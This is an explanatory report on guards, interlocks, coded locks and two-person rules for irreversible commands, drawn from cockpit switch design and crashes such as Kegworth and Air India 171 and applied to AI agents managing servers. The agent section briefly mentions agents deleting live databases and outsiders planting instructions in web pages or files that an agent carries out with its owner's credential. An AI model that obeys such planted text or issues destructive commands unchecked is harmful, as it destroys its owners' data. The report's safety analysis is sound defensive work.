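# Guarded controls and two-person confirmation for irreversible actions: aviation, nuclear operations and AI agents

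## Irreversible commands and the errors that lead to them

An airline pilot can stop an engine by moving a switch that cuts off its fuel. A computer operator can type one line that deletes a database volume, the virtual disk that holds, for example, a company's customer records. Pilots cut off the fuel at the end of every flight, and operators routinely delete old volumes to stop paying for them. But if a pilot picks the wrong engine just before landing, or an operator picks the wrong volume, people may be harmed before anyone can correct the mistake.

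Irreversible commands worry the people who run aircraft and nuclear weapons. Over several decades, they have put covers over switches, fitted devices that block a command at the wrong moment, locked weapons with codes, and made crews speak an action aloud or carry it out in pairs. Anyone who lets an AI agent (a language model that issues commands to software) run servers and databases now has the same problem.

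A command is irreversible if undoing it would take longer than the time before it causes harm. Both times depend on the circumstances as well as on the switch or typed command, so a command that is harmless on one occasion can be irreversible on another.

Regulators who write the rules for building airliners assume that crews will sometimes need to restart an engine. The US regulation, reproduced in Chan Robles' *14 C.F.R. Subpart E*, requires a means of restarting any engine in flight. The manufacturer must also establish a range of altitudes and airspeeds within which each engine can restart. If all the engines have stopped and the air flowing through them turns them too slowly to generate electricity for ignition, the aircraft must have an independent source of power.

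Restarting an engine takes time even when it works. STAT Times' *AAIB report finds fuel supply cut off after Air India 787 liftoff* quotes Indian accident investigators on how a Boeing 787 engine relights. When a pilot moves the fuel switch back to "run" in flight, the engine's control computer automatically turns on ignition and fuel. A rising exhaust temperature indicates that the fuel has lit. The engine core, which has been slowing down the whole time, must then speed up again before thrust returns.

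Reversing an error can also take height. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a checklist that US Airways once gave its Airbus A320 crews for the loss of both engines. The crew set the engines to idle and dived to reach 300 knots, the best speed for relighting. Crews practised this only from high altitude, such as 20,000 feet, and typically had one engine running again by about 8,000 feet. A pilot who accidentally closes a fuel switch at 20,000 feet therefore has a fair chance of reversing the error, but the same error is irreversible seconds before landing because there is too little height left to restart the engine.

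For the database, the two durations depend mostly on backups. Suppose a company backs up a volume every night and needs four hours to restore it. A four-hour wait does no harm if the volume holds last year's marketing reports, but if it holds a hospital's current drug orders, harm may begin within minutes, and whatever staff entered since the last backup is permanently lost. If the only backup was on the deleted volume, U has no upper limit.

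Some commands remove the means of undoing them. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman describes an experimental text editor with separate modes for entering text and giving commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to restore it.

### Four routes to a harmful command

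A harmful command can result from a slip, a mistake, an unauthorised act or an equipment fault. The first two are human errors, and psychologists have studied them closely.

A slip is an error in which a person intends the right action but carries out another. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He proposed that skilled action runs on schemas, organised units of memory that can direct movement. A person activates the top-level schema ("drive home"), and the lower ones for steering, braking and turning then start automatically when the surroundings match their conditions, largely without attention. The match need not be exact. In Norman's example, a driver sets out for the fish store along a route almost identical to the way home. If the schema for the one unusual turning is not active enough at the right moment, the driver follows the habitual route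 home instead.

James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to habits of this sort. These slips are most common in familiar surroundings, during well-practised tasks, when something else has captured the person's attention. A cockpit on its fourth flight of the day and an operations desk on a quiet afternoon both fit that description. Being good at the job gives little protection, because practice makes the action automatic.

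A mistake is an error in which a person does what they intended, but the intention rests on a wrong belief. Norman left mistakes out of his study, taking intentions as given and ignoring failures of decision-making and problem-solving. Reason separates slips from mistakes by asking first whether the actions went as planned, and then whether the plan was adequate to its goal. In his medical examples, a physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need a different one, has made a mistake.

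Reason further divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based. In rule-based mistakes, people misapply a good rule, apply a bad one or fail to apply a good one, often because a new situation resembles a familiar pattern. In knowledge-based mistakes, they have no rule to apply and must work out a solution on the spot. An emergency can produce either kind, depending on whether the crew has trained for something that looks similar.

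People also tend to notice slips more easily than mistakes. Norman argues that catching a slip requires a discrepancy between what the person expected and what happened, and some monitoring process that compares the two. A slip produces the discrepancy, often at once, and many people catch themselves with the wrong object already in hand. After a mistake, events may go as the person expected for some time. A person asked "did you mean to do that?" will say no after a slip but will truthfully say yes after a mistake.

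The severity of an error's consequences has little to do with how foolish the error was. Reason observes that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, while a similar lapse of attention at the controls of a hazardous plant can contribute to a disaster. He warns against assuming, as managers, journalists and lawyers often do, that a fatal outcome must result from a monumental blunder.

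An unauthorised act is a command that someone gives knowingly and without authority. The person may be an outsider with a stolen password, or an insider such as an officer who tries to release a weapon without an order. Such a person understands the command and wants its effect, so clearer labels and better training would not prevent the act.

The remaining cause is a fault that issues a command nobody gave. Damaged insulation may energise a wire that a switch normally controls, or a program error may send a deletion request. Accidentally knocking a switch with a knee falls between a fault and a human error. Reason would class it as an involuntary action rather than an error, because the person had no prior intention to act. It is simpler to group it with slips, since a person moved the control without meaning to.

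Equipment responds to a command in the same way whatever caused it. A fuel valve closes on the same signal whether the pilot's hand slipped, the pilot misread an instrument, or a wire shorted.

### The right action on the wrong object

A wrong-target error is the right kind of action applied to the wrong object, such as the healthy engine or the live database. Norman's collection includes household examples of what he calls description errors, in which a person's mental description of the intended act is too loose to pick out one object from those nearby. One person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Another, meaning to measure out rice, poured cooking oil into the measuring cup because the rice and oil were both in glass containers on the counter. Reason adds a case from the *Spectator* of 1711, in which a gentleman walking by the Thames meant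 to keep an odd pebble and put away his watch, but threw the watch into the river and pocketed the pebble.

All of these are slips, but a wrong-target error can also be a mistake. For example, a pilot may have two fuel switches side by side and a failing left engine. A pilot who means to close the left switch but closes the right one has made a slip. A pilot who misreads the instruments, believes the right engine is failing and closes its switch as intended has made a mistake. The healthy engine stops either way, as one did before the 1989 crash at Kegworth in England.

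The same two errors can occur with files and databases. An operator may know which of two volumes to delete but click on the line below it, or may have chosen the wrong volume beforehand. *Human Error*, a set of University of Alberta course slides, gives deciding on the wrong version of a file to delete as an example of a mistake.

Some errors are hard to classify as slips or mistakes. For example, an operator might have two identical windows open, one connected to a test system and the other to the live one, and type a deletion into the live window, believing it is the test window. Norman would probably call this a mode error, in which an action suits the situation the person has in mind but not the actual one, and he classes mode errors as slips. By the definitions used here it is a mistake, because the operator typed the intended command into the intended window but was wrong about which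 system it was connected to. The classification matters less in practice than the fact that the operator has no sense of having done anything odd.

A badly designed screen can invite both slips and mistakes. In a later paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman argued that many existing computer systems are conducive to slips. One example is Hawaii's missile-alert software, which the US Federal Communications Commission criticised for using the same interface, confirmation sequence and language for drills as for real alerts. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) notes that such a design could easily lead to slips, even if a particular false alert began as a mistake.

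### Five kinds of safeguard

A guard requires a person to open a cover, release a lock or make an extra movement before operating a control. A simple example is a hinged cap over a switch. Designers added guards to block slips. If someone brushes the panel, or reaches for the guarded switch instead of the one next to it, their hand hits the cap first.

An interlock is a device that blocks a command unless the system is in a specified state. On many aircraft, for example, the lever that raises the landing gear will not move to "up" while the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight. An interlock responds only to the machine's state, so it can be designed to guard against both slips and mistakes about that state.

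Nuclear weapons use coded signals, patterns that a device must receive before it will act, to guard against both unauthorised use and faults. A secret code prevents unauthorised use because the crew does not have it until someone with authority releases it. To guard against faults, the device requires a long and unusual pattern of electrical pulses that a short circuit or a fire is very unlikely to produce by chance.

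In challenge and response, one person calls out an item and another checks it and answers aloud. Pilots work through checklists this way. The main purpose is to catch slips and forgotten steps by making someone look at each control at a set moment instead of relying on memory.

The two-person rule allows a specified task only when two authorised people are present, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. It was originally meant to prevent unauthorised acts, because a lone insider would have to deceive or recruit the second person. The second person must understand the task well enough to see that something is wrong, so presence alone does not satisfy the rule. A second click by the same person does not satisfy it either. According to UXmatters, the Federal Communications Commission also criticised the Hawaiian software for letting a single employee both issue a real alert and confirm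 it.

### AI agents and approval prompts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to software tools. The model only produces text, so a second program turns that text into action. When someone types a task, such as freeing disk space on a test server, this program passes it to the model with a description of the available tools, such as a command line or a cloud company's interface for creating and deleting machines. The model answers with text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, including the target.

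The surrounding program reads that text and sends the command with a credential, such as a password or digital key, that entitles its holder to act on certain systems. The server checks the credential and, if it is valid for that action, carries out the command. The program adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model writes the next command. In a long task, an agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

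Some of the infrastructure commands an AI agent issues may be destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data or remove a running service. Agents have already deleted live databases with such commands. A destructive command is not always irreversible, because a spare copy that takes a minute to bring into service may replace what was lost quickly enough. The credential used to issue a command identifies an account but not the reasons for the command, so it can't be used to tell a good deletion from a bad one.

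"Slip" and "mistake" describe human errors and fit a language model only loosely, because it is unclear what would count as a model's intention. But agents often write out a plan before they act, and an observer can compare the command with the plan. If the plan names the test database and the command names the live one, the error resembles a slip. If the model has wrongly inferred that the live database is the test one, the command matches the plan and the error resembles a mistake. An outsider could also cause an unauthorised act by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, since the agent may carry them out with its owner's credential. A fault in the surrounding program could also send a command twice or to the wrong address.

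An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse an agent's command before it runs. The program surrounding the model holds back the command, displays it and waits. If the person allows the command, the program sends it. If the person refuses, the program reports the refusal to the model, which may propose something else. Users can often choose which commands need approval, and may be able to approve a whole class of them in advance.

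The person usually sees the text of the command, sometimes with the model's own explanation of its purpose. A deletion command may show the name of a volume but not whether another copy exists or which services are using the volume. To find out, the person has to look outside the prompt.

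## Switch covers, locks and interlocks in the cockpit

A guarded toggle switch takes two movements to operate instead of one, because the user must lift a hinged cap, often made of red plastic, before flipping the small lever underneath. The lever joins or separates the metal contacts that carry the electrical signal. Integrated Publishing's *MS25224H*, a copy of the US military's standard sheet for one family of these guards, requires the cap to stay open or closed, wherever the user leaves it. Opening the cap must not change the position of the contacts, and closing it must put the lever in the position that the drawing labels A.

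Suppose the switch opens a valve that dumps fuel overboard, and position A is "off". The pilot first lifts the cap, which stays open by itself and leaves the pilot's hand free. The valve is still shut. The pilot then flips the toggle from A to B, and the valve opens. To stop the flow, the pilot can push the cap down, which moves the toggle back to A.

Lifting the cap has no effect by itself, so a pilot who lifts the wrong one can read the label and close it again without harm. Closing the cap returns the switch to A, so a closed cap also shows at a glance that the switch is there. But this automatic return helps only if A is the safe position. If A stopped a pump that had to keep running, a pilot who closed an open cap to tidy the panel would stop the pump. For equipment with no position that is safe in every phase of flight, designers can use guards that close over the toggle in either position,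 but pilots then can't quickly return the switch to A by closing the guard.

A cap does little to help the pilot find the right switch. If two identical capped switches sit side by side, a pilot who reaches for the left one but lifts the cap on the right will feel no difference.

### Other ways to prevent accidental operation

The cap is one of several methods in MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Revision F, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999), devotes more than 40 pages to controls, from rotary knobs to touch screens. The department has since reissued the standard, as revision H in 2020. The 1999 revision gives designers seven ways to prevent accidental operation:

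- Place and orient the control so that an operator is unlikely to strike it during the normal sequence of movements.
- Recess it, or surround it with a physical barrier.
- Cover or guard it.
- Require an extra movement, such as pulling the control out of a notch, or require the operator to move a related control first.
- Add resistance, such as friction or a spring, so that the control needs a definite or sustained effort.
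- Add a lock that stops the control at each position, where the operator must go through the positions in order.
- Make the control rotate, since a stray knock is more likely to push than to turn.

The standard calls the extra movement in the fourth method an "interlock." This report counts a pull or a lift as a guard, because anyone can perform it whatever state the machine is in.

Whichever method the designer picks, the operator must still be able to use the control in the time available. A padlock would prevent nearly all accidental engine shutdowns, but it would also delay a crew with an engine on fire. Protection on an emergency control must therefore add very little delay, usually a fraction of a second.

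Boeing protects its fuel switches with an extra movement. Each engine has one switch, on the stand between the pilots, that either supplies fuel or cuts it off. A raised stop called a detent holds the lever in place, so the pilot has to lift the lever over it while moving the switch to the other position.

Moving a fuel switch to cutoff stops the engine's fuel almost at once. In *Posts about* (2025), a collection of messages about these switches from a pilots' forum, the contributor tdracer describes the wiring. The switch signals two valves to close. The one in the engine's fuel control shuts almost instantly, and the other, further upstream in the wing, takes about a second. The 787 delays the signal by roughly a quarter of a second so that the electrical system can reconfigure without cutting power to the rest of the aircraft. If the aircraft's power fails, both valves stay in their last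 commanded position. The switch works wherever the thrust levers are set, so a pilot can shut down an engine at full power.

The lock itself can fail without anyone noticing. The FAA's *Engine Fuel and Control* (2018) explains that Boeing 737 operators reported in 2018 finding fuel switches installed with the locking feature disengaged. Such a switch still supplies and cuts off fuel normally, but a knock can move it. A pilot who habitually lifts the switch would not discover the fault. The FAA suggested trying to move the switch without lifting it while the aircraft is on the ground, and replacing it if it moves.

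The FAA sent this advice to owners of about a dozen Boeing types, including the 787, because their switches had a similar design. It recommended the check "at the earliest opportunity" but did not require it. The FAA issues binding orders to aircraft owners, called airworthiness directives, only for unsafe conditions, and it judged from the limited data it had that this problem was not one. It also recommended replacing one part used on 737s with a version that had an improved lock.

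A working lock can also fail to engage. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated a Boeing 717 whose right engine appeared to fail on the way to Karratha in Western Australia. While working through the checklist, the crew noticed that the right fuel switch was off, so they restarted the engine and continued. The airline examined the switches and found nothing wrong with them. It then warned its 717 crews that a pilot could set a switch to "on" without seating it in the detent, and that a wristband or long shirt cuff could catch a switch and pull it to "off" in flight. A switch that isn't seated has little to stop it from moving if something catches it. The airline did not establish that either problem had occurred.

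### What the airworthiness rules require

US regulation 14 CFR 25.1189 requires every airliner to have protection against accidental fuel cutoff. The rule deals mainly with fire. Each engine must have a means of shutting off fuel and other flammable fluids so that they don't feed a fire, and closing the valve for one engine must not cut off fuel to the others. Paragraph (f) requires a means of guarding against accidental operation of the shutoff and a way for the crew to reopen it in flight.

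The second requirement matters because no guard is perfect. If someone moves the switch by mistake despite the lock, the pilot can move it back. But the rule doesn't specify how high the aircraft must be for that to work. It also lets the manufacturer choose the guard, which could be a cap, a lift-over detent or a barrier.

A separate rule, 14 CFR 25.1155, covers reverse thrust and low propeller pitch. A jet's thrust reverser redirects air forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A propeller has a similar effect when its blades turn to a very flat angle, below the range used in flight. Either can be catastrophic in the air. The rule is more specific than the one for fuel, as it requires a positive lock or stop at flight idle, the lowest power setting for flight. The crew must make a "separate and distinct" movement to take the control past it.

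Both rules use the word "inadvertent", and a crew can meet the second by lifting a trigger. In October 2011 a Dash 8, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed near Madang in Papua New Guinea, killing 28 of the 32 people aboard. Papua New Guinea's accident investigators found that during the descent the power levers moved back past the flight idle stop, and both propellers then overspeeded. Dash 8 pilots must lift triggers to move the levers past that stop. The aircraft that crashed lacked a device, available for the type, that keeps the propellers out of the low range in flight even if the levers are past the stop.

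The European version of the rule, CS 25.1155, now requires a device of that kind. It keeps the lock and the separate movement, and adds a means of preventing both inadvertent and intentional selection of reverse thrust or low pitch outside the conditions approved for it. It also forbids any override. If a crew lifts the trigger at 10,000 feet, the US rule lets the selection take effect, while the European rule requires the aircraft to block it.

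The US rule 14 CFR 25.777 also requires each cockpit control to be placed for convenient use and to prevent confusion and inadvertent operation. It is the only one of these rules that deals directly with reaching for one control and operating its neighbour by mistake.

### The engine fire handle

Each engine on a large airliner also has an emergency shutoff for fires. On Boeing aircraft, the pilot pulls a handle that cuts off the engine's fuel and isolates its hydraulic fluid, electrical generator and hot air supply to the cabin. Pulling the handle also arms the fire extinguishers, and twisting it then discharges them. According to tdracer, the handle closes the same fuel valves as the ordinary switch but through separate wiring, routed apart so that debris from a disintegrating engine is less likely to cut both sets of wires.

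The engine fire handle is locked in place during normal flight. On the Boeing 777, for example, the warning system lights the handle and releases its mechanical lock when detectors around that engine sense a fire. Moving the engine's fuel switch to cutoff also releases the lock, on the reasoning that the crew has already decided to shut the engine down. The crew can also use a manual override if they see flames that a failed detector has missed.

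A lock that opens on a fire signal is an interlock. A cover only takes effort to open, so a pilot who is wrong about the fire can still get past it. The fire handle's lock depends on a signal from the engine. If the left engine is burning and a pilot pulls the right handle, the handle stays locked even if the pilot hasn't noticed the mistake.

On the Airbus A320, the pilot instead performs the same function by lifting a guard and pressing a button, which works whether or not the detectors have sensed a fire. When they sense one, the affected engine's button lights up red, which gives the pilot a strong cue, but pressing the other button still shuts off the other engine.

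Boeing's interlock has its own gaps. Moving the wrong engine's fuel switch to cutoff also releases that engine's fire handle. The fuel switch itself has no interlock, and pilots have used it to shut down the wrong engine without touching a fire handle. A false fire warning releases the handle of a healthy engine, and a crew that trusts the warning may pull it.

The fuel switches could also have an interlock that prevents the crew from cutting off a healthy engine, but it could block shutdowns the crew needs. The crew may need to stop an engine because of severe vibration, for example, which a fire detector can't register. If both engines fail, some Boeing checklists have the crew move both fuel switches to cutoff and then back to "run", which resets the engines' control computers and begins a restart. An interlock that blocked a double cutoff in flight would prevent that recovery. The interlock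 would also have to let the pilots cut the fuel before a crash landing, when they want as little fuel as possible flowing to hot engines.

Strict interlock conditions will sometimes block a command that would have saved the aircraft, but looser conditions or an override can let a wrong command through, so the designer has to choose between these errors. The choice is fairly easy for the fire handle, because pilots rarely need it without a fire and can use the override when they do. It is harder for fuel switches, which have too many legitimate uses for a simple condition to cover.

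### Two engines shut down by accident

On 30 June 1987 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 took off from Los Angeles for Cincinnati with 202 people on board. An amber light came on, warning of a fuel-flow problem. The captain meant to press two square buttons that would switch the engines' electronic controls to manual. Instead, the captain pulled two round knobs about two inches away, which cut off the fuel to both engines, according to the FAA's account in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Revokes Flight Permit of Delta Pilot*.

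The aircraft descended towards the Pacific while the crew told passengers to put on life jackets. Restarting the engines took about a minute, and by then the 767 was at 500 feet, according to the newspaper. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 767-232 N103DA, Tuesday 30 June 1987* (2012) gives 600 feet, and puts the shutdown at about 2,200 feet. The flight went on to Cincinnati. At either height, the same error a little earlier in the climb would probably have been irreversible.

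The captain's error was a slip, much like that of Norman's driver, who missed the turning for the fish store. Pilots reached for that part of the cockpit mostly to turn fuel on or off, so the captain operated the fuel switches out of habit. In tdracer's account, the buttons for the electronic controls were directly above the fuel switches. If one of the electronic controls failed, the procedure was to switch off both, because the thrust levers would otherwise be uneven. The captain therefore meant to switch off the electronic control for each engine, and instead shut down both engines. The second engine, which protects an aircraft well against a single mechanical failure, did not protect it against this slip.

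A locking detent protects much less against this slip than against a stray sleeve. For an accidental cutoff, something must reach the switch and then make the extra movement. A sleeve seldom lifts a lever and moves it sideways, but a pilot whose hand has begun its normal shutdown routine will do so almost every time, because the movement is part of the routine. The newspaper's description of how the captain "pulled" the knobs fits that explanation.

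It was also the second such event on a 767 in little more than a year. On 31 March 1986 a United Airlines 767 lost both engines at about 3,000 feet after leaving San Francisco. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 767-222 N609UA, Monday 31 March 1986* (2012) records the official finding that the captain had inadvertently cut off the fuel, with low blood sugar as a contributing factor. The crew restarted both engines and returned to land. (The forum account has only one engine recovering, but the investigators' record is the better source.)

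The FAA issued an emergency order revoking the Delta captain's licence to fly airliners, and told the captain in writing that the errors showed a lack of the necessary qualifications. Delta returned the co-pilot to flying after a preliminary inquiry. Aviation Safety Network reports that guards were added afterwards. tdracer describes a more thorough change, in which an airworthiness directive required airlines to move the electronic-control switches to the panel above the pilots' heads. The guards may have come first and the move later, though neither account mentions both.

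Moving the switches was probably a better remedy than a guard. A guard makes the wrong movement harder once the pilot's hand is at the switch, but after the move, a pilot going for the electronic controls reaches upwards, away from the fuel switches. Writing in June 2025, tdracer knew of no accidental double shutdown on a 767 since the change. This is weak evidence of how well the change worked, because it is one contributor's recollection and such shutdowns were already rare. But revoking one pilot's licence could not have prevented the next pilot from reaching for the same spot, as two captains at different airlines had already done.

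### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, a London-bound Air India Boeing 787 crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026) reports that the crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after take-off, about a second apart. On the cockpit voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The report does not identify which pilot asked the question.

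Someone returned the first switch to "run" about ten seconds after the cutoff, and the second about four seconds later. Both engines relit, and one had begun to recover speed. The means of restoring fuel that the US rule requires had worked, but the aircraft was too low for either engine to deliver useful thrust in time.

Investigators looked at the locks because of the FAA's 2018 advice. AVweb's *Air India Report Confirms Fuel Cutoff* reported that Air India had not carried out the suggested checks, which were voluntary. According to the preliminary report, the airline had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023 for reasons unrelated to the switches, and nobody had reported a defect in them since. India's regulator then ordered airlines to inspect the locks on all their 787s and 737s by 21 July 2025, and South Korea prepared a similar order, according to AirlineRatings'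 *Which Airlines are Ordering Fuel Switch Checks and Why?*.

A year later, the Indian government told parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel switch, including its detents, had found no abnormality. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) presents this as a finding about the aircraft that crashed. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) connects the tests to a different 787, whose pilot reported a faulty switch after flying from London to Bengaluru in February 2026. The second account is more likely, because both articles describe the tests as part of the airworthiness checks that followed events in February, and the regulator had ordered them because of the Bengaluru aircraft. If so, the result makes a widespread design defect less likely, but it cannot show that the locks on the crashed aircraft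 were engaged. Air India had also checked the switches across its operational 787 fleet after the pilot's February report and found no defects.

Even the work on the Bengaluru aircraft was unfinished in July, when the manufacturer was still inspecting the complete module that holds the switches. The crash investigation was also late. *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that analysis of the engines was still under way. In July the minister said that the inquiry was in its final stages and that investigators were examining all probable causes. They had not published a final report by 18 November 2026, and their preliminary report does not identify who or what moved the switches.

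Whether the lock could have prevented the cutoff depends on what caused it. If an object or a hand brushed both switches, a working lock should have stopped it, so at least one lock was probably disengaged or badly seated. The one-second gap would also need explaining, because a single knock would tend to move two adjacent levers at about the same time. If a pilot made a slip like the one in the Delta cockpit, both locks could have been working, because the pilot would have lifted each lever as at the end of every flight. An electrical fault that sent a false cutoff signal would bypass the lock, which restrains only the lever.

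A person who moved the switches on purpose would also meet almost no resistance. Pilots on the forum disagreed about whether one hand could move both switches at once. One thought it possible because the switches are so close together, while another called it extremely difficult and said that pilots learn to shut down one engine at a time. The dispute hardly matters for a deliberate act, since a person can lift and move one lever after the other in a second. The lock ensures only that a hand moves the lever, and it works the same way at a few hundred feet as it does at the gate.

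A stronger lock would not solve this, because the pilots have to be able to open it. An interlock could prevent both deliberate and accidental cutoffs by blocking a double cutoff while both engines are running normally near the ground. It would need reliable sensors for height and engine condition, and would have to release the switches as soon as an engine began to fail. A false reading could leave a crew unable to cut off the fuel just before a forced landing. The US rule on fuel shutoffs requires manufacturers to guard only against inadvertent operation, so it doesn't require an interlock like this.

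## The 1989 Kegworth crash

On 8 January 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 shut down the aircraft's healthy engine. Unlike the Delta captain, who meant to press one pair of controls and pulled another, they shut down the engine they intended to. The aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth in Leicestershire, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

In its official report, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reconstructed the flight from the data and voice recorders and the pilots' statements.

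### The flight by the clock

The aircraft left Heathrow for Belfast at 19:52 with the first officer, or co-pilot, flying. At 20:05, as it climbed through 28,300 feet, the outer part of one of the left engine's 38 fan blades broke off. The blade had cracked from metal fatigue caused by a vibration that the engine's certification tests had not revealed.

The missing piece unbalanced the fan and disturbed the air flowing into the engine. The engine began to surge, meaning that the airflow through its compressor repeatedly broke down and hot gas pushed forwards. People in the cabin heard thuds, and the walls of the forward galley shook. Blade tips also rubbed against the soft seals around them, causing a burning smell. The air conditioning carried the smell into the cockpit, but no fire warning sounded.

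The first officer said they had a fire. Eight seconds after the blade broke, the captain disconnected the autopilot and took control, then asked which engine it was. The first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the failure, the captain said, "Okay, throttle it back." The crew disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. The first officer then closed the right throttle, and the shuddering stopped within a second or two.

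At 43 seconds the captain said "Shut it down." The FAA's *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME* points out that he did not name an engine. This left the first officer to choose. The captain then said it seemed to be running all right and suggested waiting. Air traffic controllers called, the first officer began a checklist, and the captain interrupted it to radio the airline. Meanwhile the right engine idled for about a minute and three-quarters, and either pilot could have restored its power by pushing the throttle forward. At 2 minutes 7 seconds the first officer moved the engine's start lever, which controls its fuel, to cutoff.

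The captain headed for East Midlands Airport, the airline's main base, about five nautical miles away. He flew by hand while the first officer worked the radio and read checklists. The first officer also spent two minutes trying, without success, to program the flight computer for the new destination. Nearly seven and a half minutes after the failure, the captain started to review what had happened and asked what indications they had actually had. Controllers interrupted with a new heading, a lower height and a change of radio frequency, and he never resumed the review.

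About 15 minutes after the failure, the captain increased power on the left engine to level off at 3,000 feet. The engine responded, but its vibration returned to the maximum reading. At 900 feet and 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, the engine abruptly lost power, 53 seconds before impact. The broken piece of blade had probably lodged in the lining of the engine's intake, then shaken loose and wrecked the rest of the fan.

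The captain told the first officer to restart the right engine, but it did not start. The aircraft struck a field, crossed the motorway and hit the far embankment. Thirty-nine passengers died at the scene and eight died later. All eight crew members survived, and 74 of the 79 survivors had serious injuries.

Air rushing through a stopped engine can turn it fast enough to restart, but by then the aircraft was flying too slowly for this. The other method uses compressed air from the working engine or from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies air and electricity. The failing left engine probably supplied too little air, and the crew had started the auxiliary unit but not connected its air supply. Their checklist for a double engine failure at low speed gave restart steps for only the left engine. Trimble doubted that even the correct steps would have produced power in time,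 and the FAA notes that some engines take up to three minutes to start in flight.

The shutdown was reversible for most of the descent. When the captain levelled off at 3,000 feet, the aircraft was still fast enough for a restart using the starter, and he had more than four minutes left. Nobody touched the lever again, but the shutdown became irreversible as the aircraft lost speed and height.

### Why the pilots blamed the right engine

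Nobody knows why the first officer blamed the right-hand engine, and he could not remember what he had seen on the instruments. The left engine's fan speed swung between 99 and 74 per cent for 22 seconds while the right engine's readings stayed steady. But the swings paused for about six seconds, and he may have looked only then. He had also been flying until moments earlier, so he had probably been watching the flight instruments more closely than the engine ones.

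The captain said afterwards that the engine instruments had given him no clear indication, so he had reasoned from the air conditioning. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he believed the cabin's air came mostly from the right engine. This reasoning would have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown. But on the 737-400, the left engine supplies some of the cabin's air and also feeds the cockpit directly, so smoke in the cockpit, if it suggested either engine, suggested the left.

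Trimble doubted that the captain's thoughts about air conditioning had much influence in so few seconds. More probably, the captain assumed that the first officer had seen something definite on the instruments and provisionally accepted his answer.

Both pilots were also new to this version of the 737. The captain had flown it for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. They had taken a one-day course on how it differed from the previous version, but the airline had no simulator with the new electronic engine displays. A pilot could therefore see abnormal readings on these displays for the first time during a real engine failure.

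Closing the right throttle was not, by itself, a serious error. If the instruments showed nothing useful, the captain could sensibly have reduced power on each engine in turn to find which one was vibrating. The pilots in effect ran the first half of that test, and the result pointed to the wrong engine.

### Why the error looked like a success

The autothrottle was adjusting both engines to hold the fan speed needed for the climb. When the left fan slowed, the autothrottle opened that engine's throttle, adding fuel to bring the speed back up. But a surging engine recovers more easily with less fuel, and the damaged engine could no longer sustain climb power, so it kept surging.

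The autothrottle also had a feature to avoid overdriving an engine that was not responding. If the fan speed fell more than 10 per cent below the target, the system temporarily lowered the target. It had just reduced the left throttle setting in this way when the crew disconnected the autothrottle. The throttle stayed at the lower setting, and the left engine stabilised.

The crew had disconnected the autothrottle so that the first officer could close the right throttle by hand. Disconnecting the autothrottle stopped the left engine's surging, and with it the shuddering, at almost exactly the moment the right engine lost power. Closing the right throttle had no effect on the shuddering. Trimble thought the accident would probably not have happened if the surging had continued.

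Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) describe how an operator who sees two events follow one another as expected may take the first to be the cause of the second. The apparent success then makes the operator more confident in a mistaken picture of the system. The official report took a similar view of the Kegworth pilots and concluded that only an exceptional crew would have questioned the link.

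Other events strengthened the crew's belief that they had shut down the damaged engine. The captain recalled less smoke after the first officer closed the throttle and none once the engine had stopped, which finally convinced him that they had acted correctly. The smoke came from blades rubbing on their seals, so it would probably have faded anyway once the blades had worn the seals back. The left engine then ran at low power during the descent, when its damage mattered least, and produced more power when the captain needed it at 3,000 feet.

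Closing the right throttle also deprived the pilots of an easy way to check their diagnosis. Two healthy engines at the same power setting should have similar readings, so before the first officer closed the throttle, a difference between them could have pointed to a fault. Afterwards, the right engine was at idle and the left near climb power, so their main readings would have differed even if both had been healthy.

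### Evidence that pointed to the left engine

The left engine's vibration gauge reached its maximum of 5 units within about two seconds of the blade failure and stayed there for about three minutes. The right engine's gauge showed less than 1. Neither pilot remembered seeing a high reading.

The gauge was easy to miss. Older panels had full-length mechanical pointers, but on this display a short bar of light moved around the edge of a small dial. At its maximum, the bar was close to the figures for the engine's oil quantity, which were the same colour and more prominent. The gauge had no warning light.

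The captain rarely looked at vibration gauges because he considered them unreliable. Older gauges also picked up vibration from other sources, such as uneven runways, and airlines had removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which he had flown. The newer system on the 737 filtered out vibration that did not match the speed of the engine's rotating parts. His training had not drawn his attention to this improvement, although Boeing had issued a bulletin in March 1988 with a procedure based on the gauge.

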